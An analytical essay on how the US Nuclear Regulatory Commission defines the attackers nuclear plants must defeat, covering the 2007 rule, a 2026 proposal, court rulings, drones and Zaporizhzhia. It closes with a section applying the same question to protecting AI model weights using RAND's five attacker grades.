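According to the staff's draft reply in the same record, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shared drafts of the secret adversary characteristics documents with licensees and the industry's trade association, partly to get their comments. The staff said that operators needed the documents to plan their defences, and that nobody had submitted secret comments on the rule. But the documents contain the details that determine how strong the attackers are. The industry could therefore comment on the most important part of the threat, while the public, including the industry's critics, could not. This was similar to the arrangement GAO had criticised a year earlier, although operators do have to know what they must defeat.

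The NRC agreed that it may not legally consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and it denied having done so. But it said that the relative cost of different ways to carry out the rule may influence the details in the adversary characteristics documents. In principle, the agency can keep cost out of the decision about adequacy by defining the attacker first and then choosing the cheapest way to deal with him. But a decision about a particular weapon could be a judgment about adequate protection or about the cost of carrying out the rule, and the reasons for it are secret.

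### The vote and Jaczko's dissent

The commissioners approved the rule in January 2007. Chairman Dale Klein and commissioners Edward McGaffigan, Jeffrey Merrifield and Peter Lyons voted for all of it, while Gregory Jaczko approved part and disapproved part.

McGaffigan replied to four campaign groups that thought the rule was too weak against a large ground assault. He wrote in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record that power plants employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, an average of 125 per site and 25 on each shift. He thought these officers could stop a larger attack than the design basis threat, and that attackers would probably need several times as many people as the defenders to be confident of winning. He also thought a large group would probably give itself away while it trained.

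This is a good reason not to assume that guards become useless against an attack larger than the design basis threat. It is less convincing as a defence of the chosen number of attackers, because an average of 25 officers doesn't show how many the least protected site has. The NRC's exercises also simulate the design basis threat, so they don't measure how well guards would do against a bigger team.

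Jaczko wanted two additions to the public description. He noted press reports of attacks abroad with more than one vehicle bomb and thought the rule should clearly cover such attacks. He also wanted it to cover attackers who arrive by air, as it already did for land and water. For existing plants, he accepted leaving out the separate threat of an airliner used as a weapon.

Jaczko was concerned about how quickly the NRC could react, and made clear that he wasn't accusing it of ignoring intelligence. Because the secret details have to fit the regulation's wording, the NRC might need a new regulation before it could require plants to prepare for two bombs or a helicopter. Lyons disagreed about threats from the air, arguing that regulations too closely focused on one kind of attack could waste resources and draw attention away from new ones. However, Jaczko's wording would have allowed the NRC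 to include airborne attackers without requiring it to, so the agency could have left them out until the evidence changed.

Jaczko also objected that the NRC had no public criteria for deciding which abilities to assume attackers have, and proposed that it publish a policy. GAO had recommended explicit criteria for the commissioners ten months earlier. An attacker would learn little from such a policy. For example, the NRC could state that it includes any weapon terrorists have used anywhere in the past ten years, without listing which weapons qualify.

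### The proposal of June 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules in response to the presidential order of May 2025. The agency took comments until 27 July 2026, and the order gives it until November 2026 to issue final rules, which could differ from the proposal.

The NRC still requires plants to protect against the attackers described in section 73.1. It proposes to change how sure operators must be of stopping those attackers, what harm they have to prevent, and which guards, barriers and drills they need.

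In the smallest but perhaps most noticeable change, the NRC would require operators to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection, the phrase it uses for safety, instead of "high assurance". It argues that the two mean the same in practice, as the commissioners decided in 2016, and that security rules shouldn't aim for zero risk. If so, the new phrase would change nothing by itself. But an inspector who thinks a defence is only just good enough will probably find it harder to demand more under the new wording, and the NRC is introducing it together with many reductions.

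### From core damage to a radiation dose

At present, a power plant must prevent attackers from significantly damaging the reactor core or sabotaging the spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent a release of radiation that would expose people to more than certain reference doses. For existing types of plant, the reference dose is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) to a person who spends two hours at the edge of the area the operator controls around the reactor. The same dose applies to someone farther away who is exposed for as long as the release lasts.

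The two objectives can give different results because a reactor sits inside a containment building. Attackers might wreck the core while the building held in most of the radioactive material. The plant would then fail under the current objective but might pass under the new one.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) objected most strongly to this change. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that guards would no longer have to prevent severe damage and a release greater than that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC estimates that the highest possible dose at the site boundary in 1979 was less than 1 millisievert, so a release within the new limit could be far larger than the one in 1979.

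The NRC gives two reasons for the change. Some new reactors don't have a conventional core, so "core damage" may not mean anything for them. And existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

Neither reason fully resolves the objection. Operators of existing plants could continue as before, but they could also choose the new objective, so the minimum would fall even if none of them chose it at first. The proposal would let operators of new reactors choose a different rule, written for advanced designs, that already has a flexible objective. The NRC asked the public whether future licensees would gain anything from changing the older rule as well. If they wouldn't, the change would mostly benefit existing plants, all of which have cores that attackers could damage.

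### When no target set is achievable

The new objective also determines how much of the rule applies. An operator that adopts it would look for "achievable" target sets. The NRC defines a target set as achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy or disable it, its loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the reference doses, and nobody could correct the situation between the end of the attack and that release.

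A plant without any achievable target set might still depend on guards to stop the attackers, or on workers to restore the cooling afterwards. The NRC calls these active measures. If such a plant needs neither, its operator is exempt from the rest of the main security rule for power reactors.

Suppose three invented reactors face exactly the same attackers, who can destroy all the cooling equipment within 20 minutes.

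| Reactor | What happens if the attackers succeed | What the operator relies on | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cools itself without pumps | The highest dose is 60 millisieverts | The design of the reactor and building | No armed response under the main security rule |
| Medium | The dose would pass 250 millisieverts after 12 hours, but workers can restore cooling in 4 | The workers and their equipment | The applicable parts of the rule, which can concentrate on making sure the workers can act |
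| Large | The dose passes 250 millisieverts within an hour, before anyone can prevent it | Guards who stop the attackers in time | The whole rule |

Today, all three would start from the same list of guards, barriers and searches unless the NRC granted an exception. Under the proposal, the small reactor might need no guards, although the NRC would still assume just as many attackers, just as well armed. Someone who checked only whether the design basis threat had been weakened would miss this difference.

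There is a good case for treating the small reactor this way, because the guards are there to protect the public from radiation, and a reactor that can't release much of it doesn't need them for that. Designers would also have a reason to make reactors safer instead of relying on more guards. The operator would still have to protect its computers and secret security information, screen its employees, and follow the rules on fuel theft.

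The exemption depends on a calculation that could change. If a later review assumed that the attackers had a larger explosive charge, they might be able to break something the designers had expected to survive. A plant with guards could hire more, but one without guards would have to create a security force or strengthen a finished building.

The NRC would also let the exempt plants relax their protections against insiders. They could drop psychological assessments and give staff brief guidance on spotting suspicious behaviour instead of full training. The NRC says human actions pose less of a risk at these plants. That would be true if the reactor were safe whatever people did to it, but an employee with months to prepare might be able to disable a feature that an armed team couldn't damage in 20 minutes. The calculation would have to include that employee as well as the armed team.

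### Guards, police and drills

Power plants currently need at least ten armed responders. The NRC would remove this minimum and let each operator work out how many it needs to defeat the attackers. It would also let plants use police or other outside forces for some or all of the response. A plant that wanted to rely on them entirely would need the Commission's approval first.

The fixed minimum of ten responders may not matter much for a large plant. If defeating the attackers takes 20 responders, a plant with ten doesn't comply under either rule. But an inspector can verify that a plant has ten responders much more easily than verify a claim that six are enough.

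If police need 20 minutes to gather in sufficient strength and guards need five, a plant that relies on police needs walls and doors that can delay attackers four times as long. UCS argues that other duties could delay the police, and that they lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. The NRC expects its alternatives to suit mostly new designs with security built in, where attackers might need much longer to cause harm. That extra time would make police delays less of a problem, but the police would still need the training and equipment to defeat the attackers.

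Many other specific requirements would become voluntary guidance, including clear zones along fences, a minimum level of lighting and particular methods of searching people and vehicles. The NRC points out that modern sensors can work better in the dark than a guard can under a lamp, so there is little reason to require lighting. Plants would still have to detect intruders, confirm the alarm, delay them and stop them.

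The proposal would also reduce how often guards practise:

| Requirement | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical drills at power plants | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full force-on-force exercise at a power plant | Every year | Every three years |
| Security training exercises at Category I facilities | Four a year | At most three a year |

Each power plant and Category I facility would still have to hold at least one full exercise of its own a year, separate from those in which the NRC tests the plant. The NRC argues that plants have mature training programmes and that full exercises take more resources than any other part of the training. It also proposes to drop compulsory written tests and the fixed minimum of 40 hours of on-the-job training.

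A guard who stays six years would take part in two full exercises instead of six. The remaining drills might be enough to keep up individual skills such as shooting, but a full exercise also tests whether the guards can coordinate under pressure. The operators' exercises will become more important after 2028, when they replace the NRC's own at power plants. The agency's argument is weakest for new operators, who don't have years of good results. The NRC asked the public whether new operators should get the same reductions.

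### Employees, computers and secrets

Some changes would relax checks on insiders at ordinary plants. The NRC would stop requiring operators to repeat credit checks on employees who already have access, because it has found that criminal record updates and colleagues' observations are more useful. Supervisors who see an employee often enough to judge his behaviour would no longer have to write an annual review. New plants, which must now introduce full access screening before fuel arrives on site, could wait until they load the fuel into the reactor.

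The agency would also cut about 19% of the computer security measures in its guidance, and let operators take credit for good practices they already follow. It would abolish the separate system for reporting cyber attacks. No operator has ever used that system, and they report such events through the general safety and security systems.

Operators could also use networked computers to view safeguards information, the sensitive but unclassified security details that they currently have to keep on standalone machines. The NRC says these restrictions are out of date and don't fit a design basis threat focused on attackers who don't work for a state. But a foreign intelligence service could copy a plant's security details and pass them to a group that intends to attack. The proposed controls would keep the files on a central system and let users only view them, which would reduce this risk but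 not remove it.

### Spent fuel stored on its own

The proposal's most far-reaching change would remove the design basis threat requirement for some stores of spent fuel. These stores hold fuel in thick casks, either outside the protected area of a working reactor or at a closed plant where all the fuel is in dry storage. Those operating under the general licence that comes with a reactor licence currently follow the reactor security rule, with some exceptions. The NRC would let them follow a different rule that does not require protection against the design basis threat, though they would still have to obey any security orders that apply to them.

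Stores with their own specific licence already follow that rule. During the 2007 revision, a commenter asked why the NRC treated the two kinds of store differently when they held nearly identical fuel in identical casks. NRC staff agreed that the rules differed but replied that an order of October 2002 had given both kinds equivalent protection, and said the agency was considering how to align the rules. The NRC now proposes to apply the design basis threat to neither kind.

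The NRC argues that a store without a reactor is much less dangerous, because attackers have no reactor to sabotage and the casks are very strong. Its studies after 2001 found that even a large aircraft would be very unlikely to cause a significant release from a cask. But explosives that attackers place by hand would test a cask differently, and in 2007 the agency was still finishing its studies of ground attacks. The case for the change depends more on the results of those ground-attack studies, which the NRC doesn't describe in its proposal.

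### The savings

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save $561 million over 30 years if it discounts future savings at 7% a year, or $1.01 billion at 3%. The industry would receive nearly all of the savings, and the NRC itself would save $3.4 million to $6.7 million.

These figures also include changes to drug testing, working hours and the handling of classified documents, so they aren't an estimate of what plants would save on guards. The savings total between $45.2 million and $51.8 million a year, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's roughly 55 nuclear plants. Staffing one armed post day and night takes about five people, so the savings would pay for only a few posts at each plant even if they all came from guards. Either the NRC doesn't expect plants to make deep cuts, or it hasn't counted what they would save by making them.

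Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the proposal simply aims to save reactor owners money, and compares it to the complacency before 2001. He adds that the NRC recently abolished the security office it created after the September 11 attacks. The NRC wouldn't deny that saving money is one aim, since the order behind the proposal calls for it, but it also wants rules that fit reactors unlike the ones its old rules were written for. The two aims lead to different rules, because a rule meant only to fit new designs could have left the requirements for existing plants unchanged.

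### Stricter rules for Category II material

UCS approves of the part of the proposal that deals with theft. UCS says the NRC has recognised that HALEU, uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, is more dangerous than previously assumed, and that the proposal would require operators to protect it more vigorously.

The rules for Category II material date from 1979. After September 2001, NRC studies found new weaknesses, and the agency ordered extra security measures at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material. It wrote none specifically for Category II because only research reactors and similar facilities held such material at the time, and it dealt with those individually. According to the NRC, this left a gap in the requirements for new users of HALEU.

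Under the new rule, a Category II site would have to detect a theft promptly, delay thieves who try to take material in bulk, and have several layers of protection. It would also have to study how its location and layout affect its defence, and use substitute measures when equipment breaks down or bad weather interferes with it. The NRC could add or remove requirements at a particular site, depending on the risk there.

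The stricter rules would mostly affect new licensees. The NRC considers that existing licensees with Category II material already meet the new objectives through their approved security plans and wouldn't have to change anything. Some older power plants might have to do more to secure Category II or III material that they keep outside the protected area. These are the only changes in the proposal that the NRC classes as imposing new requirements on existing licensees.

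The NRC proposes to judge Category II sites by how well their protection performs. Like the old list, though, its published explanation of the new approach doesn't specify what kind of thieves the sites must defeat, so each security plan could assume different ones.

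## Who answers for attackers stronger than the design basis threat?

A team stronger than any in the NRC's design basis threats could still attack a facility. The IAEA's guidance gives the state the main responsibility for such attackers. In the United States, two rules limit the operator's responsibility. One exempts operators from defending against enemies of the United States. The other restricts the design basis threat to attackers whom a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Neither rule requires anyone else to defend against the attackers that the operator isn't responsible for.

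### Enemies of the United States

In 1966 the power company Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, joined the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the reactors. He argued against judging the risk by the likelihood of an attack in 1967, because the reactors were expected to run until 2011.

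The hearing board asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, whether to consider an enemy attack. The Commission replied within a week that the board should not, and sent it a draft regulation to that effect. The Commission adopted the regulation in September 1967.

The rule is now section 50.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. It exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against such attacks, including sabotage. A parallel rule for newer kinds of licence, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, has the same exemption and defines the enemy as "a foreign government or other person". Section 50.13 was still in the online edition of the regulations, the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in July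 2026.

Siegel took the Commission to court and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, records three reasons for the exemption:

- A civilian company can't predict how an enemy will attack or design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon.
- The country relies on its armed forces for protection against foreign enemies, and all citizens share the cost.
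- Much of the relevant information is secret, and public hearings are a bad place to discuss the rest.

The D.C. Circuit understood the Commission to have decided that requiring applicants to prove their plants safe from foreign attack would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The court held that this decision didn't conflict with the law. It reasoned that Congress expected an applicant to show that the plant was secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984.

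This reasoning works well for bombers and missiles but badly for a few saboteurs with rifles, whom guards can fight regardless of who sent them. If the exemption depended on the attackers' identity, an operator could in theory ignore a small team because a hostile government was paying it. The guards would also have no way of knowing during an attack who was paying the team.

The NRC has therefore come to treat the exemption as a limit on the kind of attack. In 1994 the industry argued that section 50.13 excused it from building barriers against truck bombs. The NRC replied that a vehicle barrier is far more practical than a defence against missiles. Some commenters on the draft 2007 rule asked why al-Qaeda didn't count as an enemy of the state. The NRC answered that the design basis threat doesn't depend on the attackers' identity, sponsor or nationality. Attackers who are too strong are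 "beyond-DBT", whether or not they are enemies of the United States.

That reading is sensible but not obvious from the wording of section 50.13, which mentions enemies and not weapons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the 2007 vote, Commissioner Gregory Jaczko thought the agency had not adequately defined the enemy. He proposed a separate regulation under which companies' responsibility would end where only capabilities reserved for the military could stop the attackers. Beyond that point, he thought, the government would be encouraging companies to form private armies.

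The exemption also covers less than it did in 1968. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, noted that the NRC no longer has the broad freedom to ignore sabotage that Siegel's case gave its predecessor. Since Siegel's case, the agency has written its own design basis threats, and in 2005 Congress told it to revise them. The NRC now justifies leaving an attacker out mainly by pointing to what private guards can do.

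### What can a private guard force be expected to defeat?

The NRC said in 2007 that its design basis threats are based on attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". It declined to publish more detailed criteria because they would restrict its judgement.

Critics objected that this defines the threat by the defender's limits. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took the NRC to court, argued that the scope of the threat should not depend at all on what private guards can reasonably be expected to do. Others suspected that the NRC was using "reasonably" to mean "affordably", which would be unlawful because the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate.

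The strength of a guard force isn't fixed, so the test gives no answer until someone decides how many guards a company can reasonably be expected to employ. In an invented example, officials consider a team of 12 attackers credible. A plant's 20 guards could defeat a team of eight, and 30 guards could defeat all 12. Officials probably couldn't choose between 20 and 30 guards without considering wages. If they choose 20, the design basis threat becomes eight attackers, even though they still consider 12 credible.

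The NRC replied that it bases the threat on intelligence, its own experience and the legal limits on guards, not on cost. Guards can generally carry only weapons available to civilians. In 2005 Congress allowed the agency to authorise better ones, but the most powerful weapons are still reserved for the military and the police. The NRC considered it unreasonable to set a threat that guards could defeat only with weapons they aren't allowed to have.

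This answers the criticism about cost better than the criticism about law. The NRC acknowledges that the law on weapons affects the design basis threat, and adds that the design basis threat could grow if guards become more capable. Congress could therefore change the design basis threat by changing what guards may carry, even if the real attackers stayed the same. This is acceptable if the design basis threat is a list of the operator's duties, but readers who take it for a description of the danger will underestimate the danger.

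In the aircraft case, the Ninth Circuit accepted the test and found no evidence that it was based on cost. The court suggested that a limit on the number of guards might reflect the practical difficulty of maintaining a private "standing army". That difficulty could explain why a plant doesn't employ 500 guards, but not why it would employ 20 rather than 30.

### Who deals with the rest?

Several commenters on the draft rule wanted a clear line between the operator's responsibility and the government's. The NRC said this was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred to have operators, police and federal agencies plan together, so that a plant under attack would get all the help available. It also expected guards to keep fighting a team stronger than the one they had prepared for, though less effectively.

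One practical reason to leave the line between the operator's and the state's responsibility vague is that police should respond without first working out whether the attackers exceed the design basis threat. But operators and the state can plan together and still have a named body in charge of what guards can't handle. The NRC can penalise an operator whose guards are unprepared, but not an army unit or a police force that arrives late.

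Some commenters argued that if private guards can't defeat every credible attacker, the government should guard the plants itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that it had no authority to put guards under federal control or to demand troops. It also thought federal guards would create two chains of command in an emergency, one for the reactor and one for security. A staff draft in the NRC's voting record estimated that federalizing the guards would require more than 7,000 new federal employees and might well cost over $1 billion a year.

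These are reasonable objections to replacing the guards who are on site every day, but they are weaker objections to a government team that arrives when the guards are losing. Jaczko proposed such a team in his vote. He modelled it on the national programme that trains and equips local firefighters and doctors to search collapsed buildings. Federal, state and local police would train together at nuclear facilities and could defend a plant or retake it. His proposal would have made a specific body responsible for attackers stronger than the design basis threat, but the final rule did not create one.

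### The threat from aircraft

Attack by aircraft is the best-known threat that exceeds the design basis threat, and it predates September 11, 2001. In November 1972, three hijackers made an airliner circle the atomic facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash it into the nuclear plant, according to Deinken's law review article *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*. The Atomic Energy Commission maintained that a crash might release only a small amount of radiation, but the plant was ordered to suspend operations.

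In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to make plants defend against a force equal to that of September 11, including attacks by air. It also wanted each plant to build a "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams with cables and netting between them. The shield would stand some distance from the important buildings, so that an airliner would hit it first. The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition.

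The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its final refusal in 2007, saying that only military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, could actively stop an airliner. Even if a plant had missiles, someone would need to confirm in time that the aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and the wreckage or a stray missile might hit people nearby. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan observed in the commission's record that even the campaign groups agreed plant guards shouldn't have such weapons.

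But a steel shield works without anyone having to decide to fire a missile. In rejecting the shield, the NRC also argued that the design basis threat describes attackers, while other regulations deal with barriers, and that existing measures already protected the public adequately. McGaffigan added that shields would provide almost no extra protection "at exorbitant cost".

He could mention cost because of the order in which the law takes the questions. The NRC must first secure adequate protection whatever the price. Once it has done that, it may weigh any further measure against its cost. The case against shields therefore rests on the judgement that plants were already safe enough, and this depended on several bodies doing different jobs:

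| Task | Who does it | Means described in 2007 | Can the NRC order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hijackers from taking control | Airlines and the federal agency for transport security | Passenger screening, air marshals, reinforced cockpit doors | No |
| Intercept a hijacked aircraft | The armed forces | Air patrols and ground-based air defences | No |
| Warn the plant | The NRC and the military commands that monitor the airspace | An agreement to pass on real-time information | Only its own part |
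| Limit the damage | The plant's operator | Emergency procedures and ways to keep the fuel cool | Yes |
| Put a shield in the way | Nobody | None | Yes, but it declined to |

Some government agencies had both the job and the means to defend against attacks by aircraft. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Defense had acted more than once to protect the airspace above particular plants after apparently credible threats. But these agencies protect the whole country, and none had a duty to send a fighter aircraft to a nuclear plant within a set number of minutes. The FAA's general notice only strongly advised pilots to stay away from power plants.

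The NRC tested the arrangements in March 2006 with a tabletop exercise, in which officials from Homeland Security, the military and the FBI talked through an aircraft attack. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers 50 miles in six minutes, and a tabletop exercise can show whether the agencies know whom to call but not whether help would arrive in time.

### A divided court

Public Citizen, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the 2007 rule, with California supporting them. In July 2009 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the NRC. The judges had to decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, an easier standard for it to meet than proving that plants could survive a crash.

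Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall, writing for the majority, reasoned that the NRC had always, at least implicitly, limited the design basis threat to attackers whom private guards could fight. Guards can fight people who arrive in a truck, but an airliner is more like a missile, because it leaves no crew to fight after impact. Once the NRC had excluded aircraft for this reason, it didn't have to consider shields in the same rule.

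She also found it plausible that other agencies would prevent most attacks and that the operators' measures would limit the harm from the rest. Adequate protection allows some risk. Quoting another appeals court's 2004 decision, she held that relying on other parts of the government to address a risk is not the same as ignoring it. Congress had told the NRC to consider air attacks but had not required it to include them in the design basis threat.

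The comparison with trucks is the least convincing part of the opinion. A concrete barrier stops a truck bomb whether or not a guard fires a shot, and the NRC had required such barriers since 1994. The majority replied that the agency had adopted them out of prudence, not because adequate protection required them. The majority made a better argument in a footnote, where it said that there are far fewer aircraft than trucks or boats, that the government regulates aircraft much more closely, and that federal agencies watch the airspace in a way they can't watch every road.

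Judge Sidney Thomas accepted the private guard test but dissented over the evidence. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies to show that an airliner was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to release enough radiation to harm the public. Thomas pointed out that the other studies in the record warned of serious harm:

- A German reactor safety organisation found in 2002 that a crash could destroy much of a reactor building and cause a radioactive leak.
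- Argonne National Laboratory warned in 1982 of serious damage to the core, or even a total meltdown.
- A 2001 NRC study of closed plants found a substantial chance of catastrophic damage to spent fuel pools.

The NRC didn't mention these studies in its rule, and it hadn't shown the judges its own studies, even in redacted form. Thomas thought this was enough to make the decision arbitrary, because an agency must explain why it rejects contrary evidence.

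He was right about the missing explanation, and the majority never really supplied one. But the older studies don't prove the NRC wrong. They describe what a crash could do, and the majority noted that the worst sequence required several failures at once, many of which depended on the plant's design. The studies also predate most of the emergency measures that the NRC ordered after 2001. But the NRC had studied only a limited number of plants in detail. The public record didn't settle the question, and the majority let the NRC answer it with evidence the court hadn't seen.

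### Limiting the damage

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat long after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. The NRC's 2002 and 2006 orders on large fires and explosions were meant to keep that cooling going, and in 2009 the agency moved the requirement into its regulations.

McGaffigan described the response to an aircraft attack in the record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The military commands tell the NRC that an aircraft has left its route, and the warning goes to the plants the aircraft might reach. Operators then put their reactors in the safest possible condition before the impact. Afterwards, they follow guidelines for a badly damaged plant. They were still writing those guidelines when he voted. He expected most attacks to end in nothing worse than "a very expensive industrial accident".

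Suppose an aircraft crash wrecks the pumps at a hypothetical plant and starts a fire. Without more water, fuel damage will begin after ten hours. Workers need two hours to get past the fire and three more to connect a portable pump, so they finish with five hours to spare. The operator can rehearse this and an inspector can time it without knowing who was flying the aircraft or why. The same pump would be just as useful after a gas explosion.

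In this way, the NRC can require an operator to prepare for the damage from an attack stronger than the design basis threat, such as an aircraft strike, without requiring it to stop the attack.

The NRC went further for new reactors. It proposed a rule in October 2007 and announced the final version in February 2009, as the Ninth Circuit recorded. Applicants must assess how the impact of a large commercial aircraft would affect their design. They must also include features that, with less reliance on human action, would keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and the spent fuel cooled or its pool intact. A designer might, for example, put two cooling systems on opposite sides of the reactor building so that one crash can't destroy both.

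The NRC still treats such a crash as beyond the design basis and leaves its prevention to the federal government. It requires the new features but describes them as a safety margin well above adequate protection. This is odd, but it follows from the order in which the questions arise under the law, because the agency can limit an extra margin to what is practicable.

The rule was aimed at reactors that had not yet been built, because moving a pump room costs little at the design stage. Operating reactors continued to depend more on workers and portable equipment. Jaczko had accepted leaving airliners out of the design basis threat for existing reactors because those reactors had emergency measures, but he wanted any new plant to withstand a crash.

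Limiting the damage, for example by cooling damaged fuel, works well against aircraft because the attack is over in seconds. It works much less well against an armed team that is still in the building, since the team can shoot the workers or smash the pump. It doesn't help against theft, because the operator can't limit what thieves do with plutonium after they have left.

### Drones

Small drones weaken the argument that persuaded the court about airliners. They are cheap and numerous, almost anyone can buy one, and air traffic radar often misses them. A guard also doesn't need a military missile to stop one. But American law treats drones as aircraft, and Congress has given the power to jam or shoot them down mainly to government agencies, so a private guard who sees one above the fence can usually only report it.

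Under the private guard test, the NRC could therefore leave drones out of the design basis threat because of what the law allows, even if suitable equipment were on sale. In 2019 it gave a different reason for not requiring plants to defend against drones. It had concluded that commercially available drones couldn't exploit any weakness in a power plant serious enough to allow sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. It also thought aerial pictures would tell attackers little, because the design basis threat already assumes they know a great deal about the plant.

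This is a better kind of reason, because it concerns what the attackers could achieve instead of who should stop them. If a drone can't cause a release, it matters less that nobody is responsible for shooting it down. But the conclusion depends on assumptions about what a drone can carry, and the war in Ukraine has since shown how quickly people can turn cheap drones into weapons. A drone could also help attackers who already know the plant's layout, by showing them where the guards are moving during an attack. They could then avoid the responders, or use a second drone to distract them.

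This makes Jaczko's proposal to cover attackers who arrive by air look more important. The text in force in July 2026 still listed only land and water vehicles. The NRC might be able to treat an armed drone as a weapon and put it in the secret documents, since the rule no longer sets an upper limit on weapons. A drone that carries the attackers' equipment over the fence would be harder to fit into the rule's wording.

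Responsibility for stopping drones is less clearly assigned than responsibility for stopping airliners. Guards on site can see a drone but mostly can't stop it. The agencies with the authority and equipment to bring it down are usually somewhere else and have no specific duty to station anyone at a plant. A drone flight of a few minutes may be over before they arrive. In practice, plants rely on thick walls and the ability to cool the fuel.

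Congress could change this by letting trained guards disable drones under federal supervision. That would carry risks, such as jamming other people's radios or bringing down a harmless aircraft. It would also remove the legal reason for leaving drones out of the design basis threat, so the NRC could justify the exclusion only by its judgement of the harm drones can do.

### The occupation of Zaporizhzhia

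On 4 March 2022, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, after a battle that set fire to a training building. They have occupied it since. No design basis threat for a civilian plant would require its guards to defeat an invading army with armoured vehicles, and a larger guard force would probably only have prolonged the battle beside six reactors.

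Ukraine's armed forces were clearly responsible for defending the country against invasion, but they weren't strong enough at that place and time. In its reasoning about enemies of the state, the NRC assumes that national defence will work. At Zaporizhzhia it didn't, and no other body was responsible for taking over.

The law of war restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, with exceptions, and Russia is bound by it. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material doesn't restrict such attacks further, because it leaves the activities of armed forces during a conflict to the law of war. Russia had a duty to spare the plant but attacked it, and nobody had both the authority and the power to make Russia leave.

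The IAEA has kept staff at the plant since September 2022. They can report on its condition and press both sides for restraint, which is valuable when each accuses the other of shelling the site. But they can't remove soldiers or repair a power line under fire. The IAEA's 2009 guide had allowed for the possibility of attackers so strong that no one would set aside resources specifically to defend against them, and an invading army is the obvious example.

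Limiting the damage was also harder than after an aircraft crash. Ukrainian employees had to keep the fuel cool while armed soldiers controlled the site. Fighting repeatedly cut the outside power that runs the pumps, and the plant had to rely on emergency diesel generators. An operator's plan for a crash assumes that workers can move freely once the fire is under control and that help can reach them, but under occupation both depend on the attacker.

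The reactors stopped generating power in September 2022, which helped more than anything else. Fuel gives off less and less heat after shutdown, so every month gave the workers more time to restore cooling if it failed. A government that can't promise to keep an army away from a plant can still give its operators more time by deciding in advance who may order an early shutdown, how much diesel to store and how to relieve exhausted staff.

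## Which attackers are AI model weights now meant to be protected from?

No government appears to have published a design basis threat for AI model weights, so each AI company largely decides for itself which thieves it should be able to stop. Companies and researchers often describe that decision using a scale from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, that sorts attackers into five grades by their resources. RAND worked out what protection each grade would require but did not say which grade a company should prepare for, and companies and governments have since given different answers.

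### What a thief gains

Weights come from a long and expensive training run. RAND (2024) cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that cost and doesn't need the training data or the developer's methods. The thief does need computers to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

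The developer also loses control over a stolen copy. It cannot block dangerous requests, watch for misuse or close accounts, as it can when customers use the model on the developer's computers. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

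The size of the weights helps the defender. The largest models take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize the architecture. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware around them lets out only one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But most commercial models have to be online to serve customers, so the developer can't disconnect them.

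None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone can download them.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls its grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprinted the definitions:

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
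|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, outsiders | Criminal gang, terrorist organisation or industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
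| OC3, insiders | Disgruntled employee | Not specified | Not specified | Much less than the outsiders | Access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Routine operation by a leading state | 100, including specialists in espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

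The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND thought the leading states could each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. So to work out which grade it faces, a company has to judge how badly a government wants its model, as well as what that government can do.

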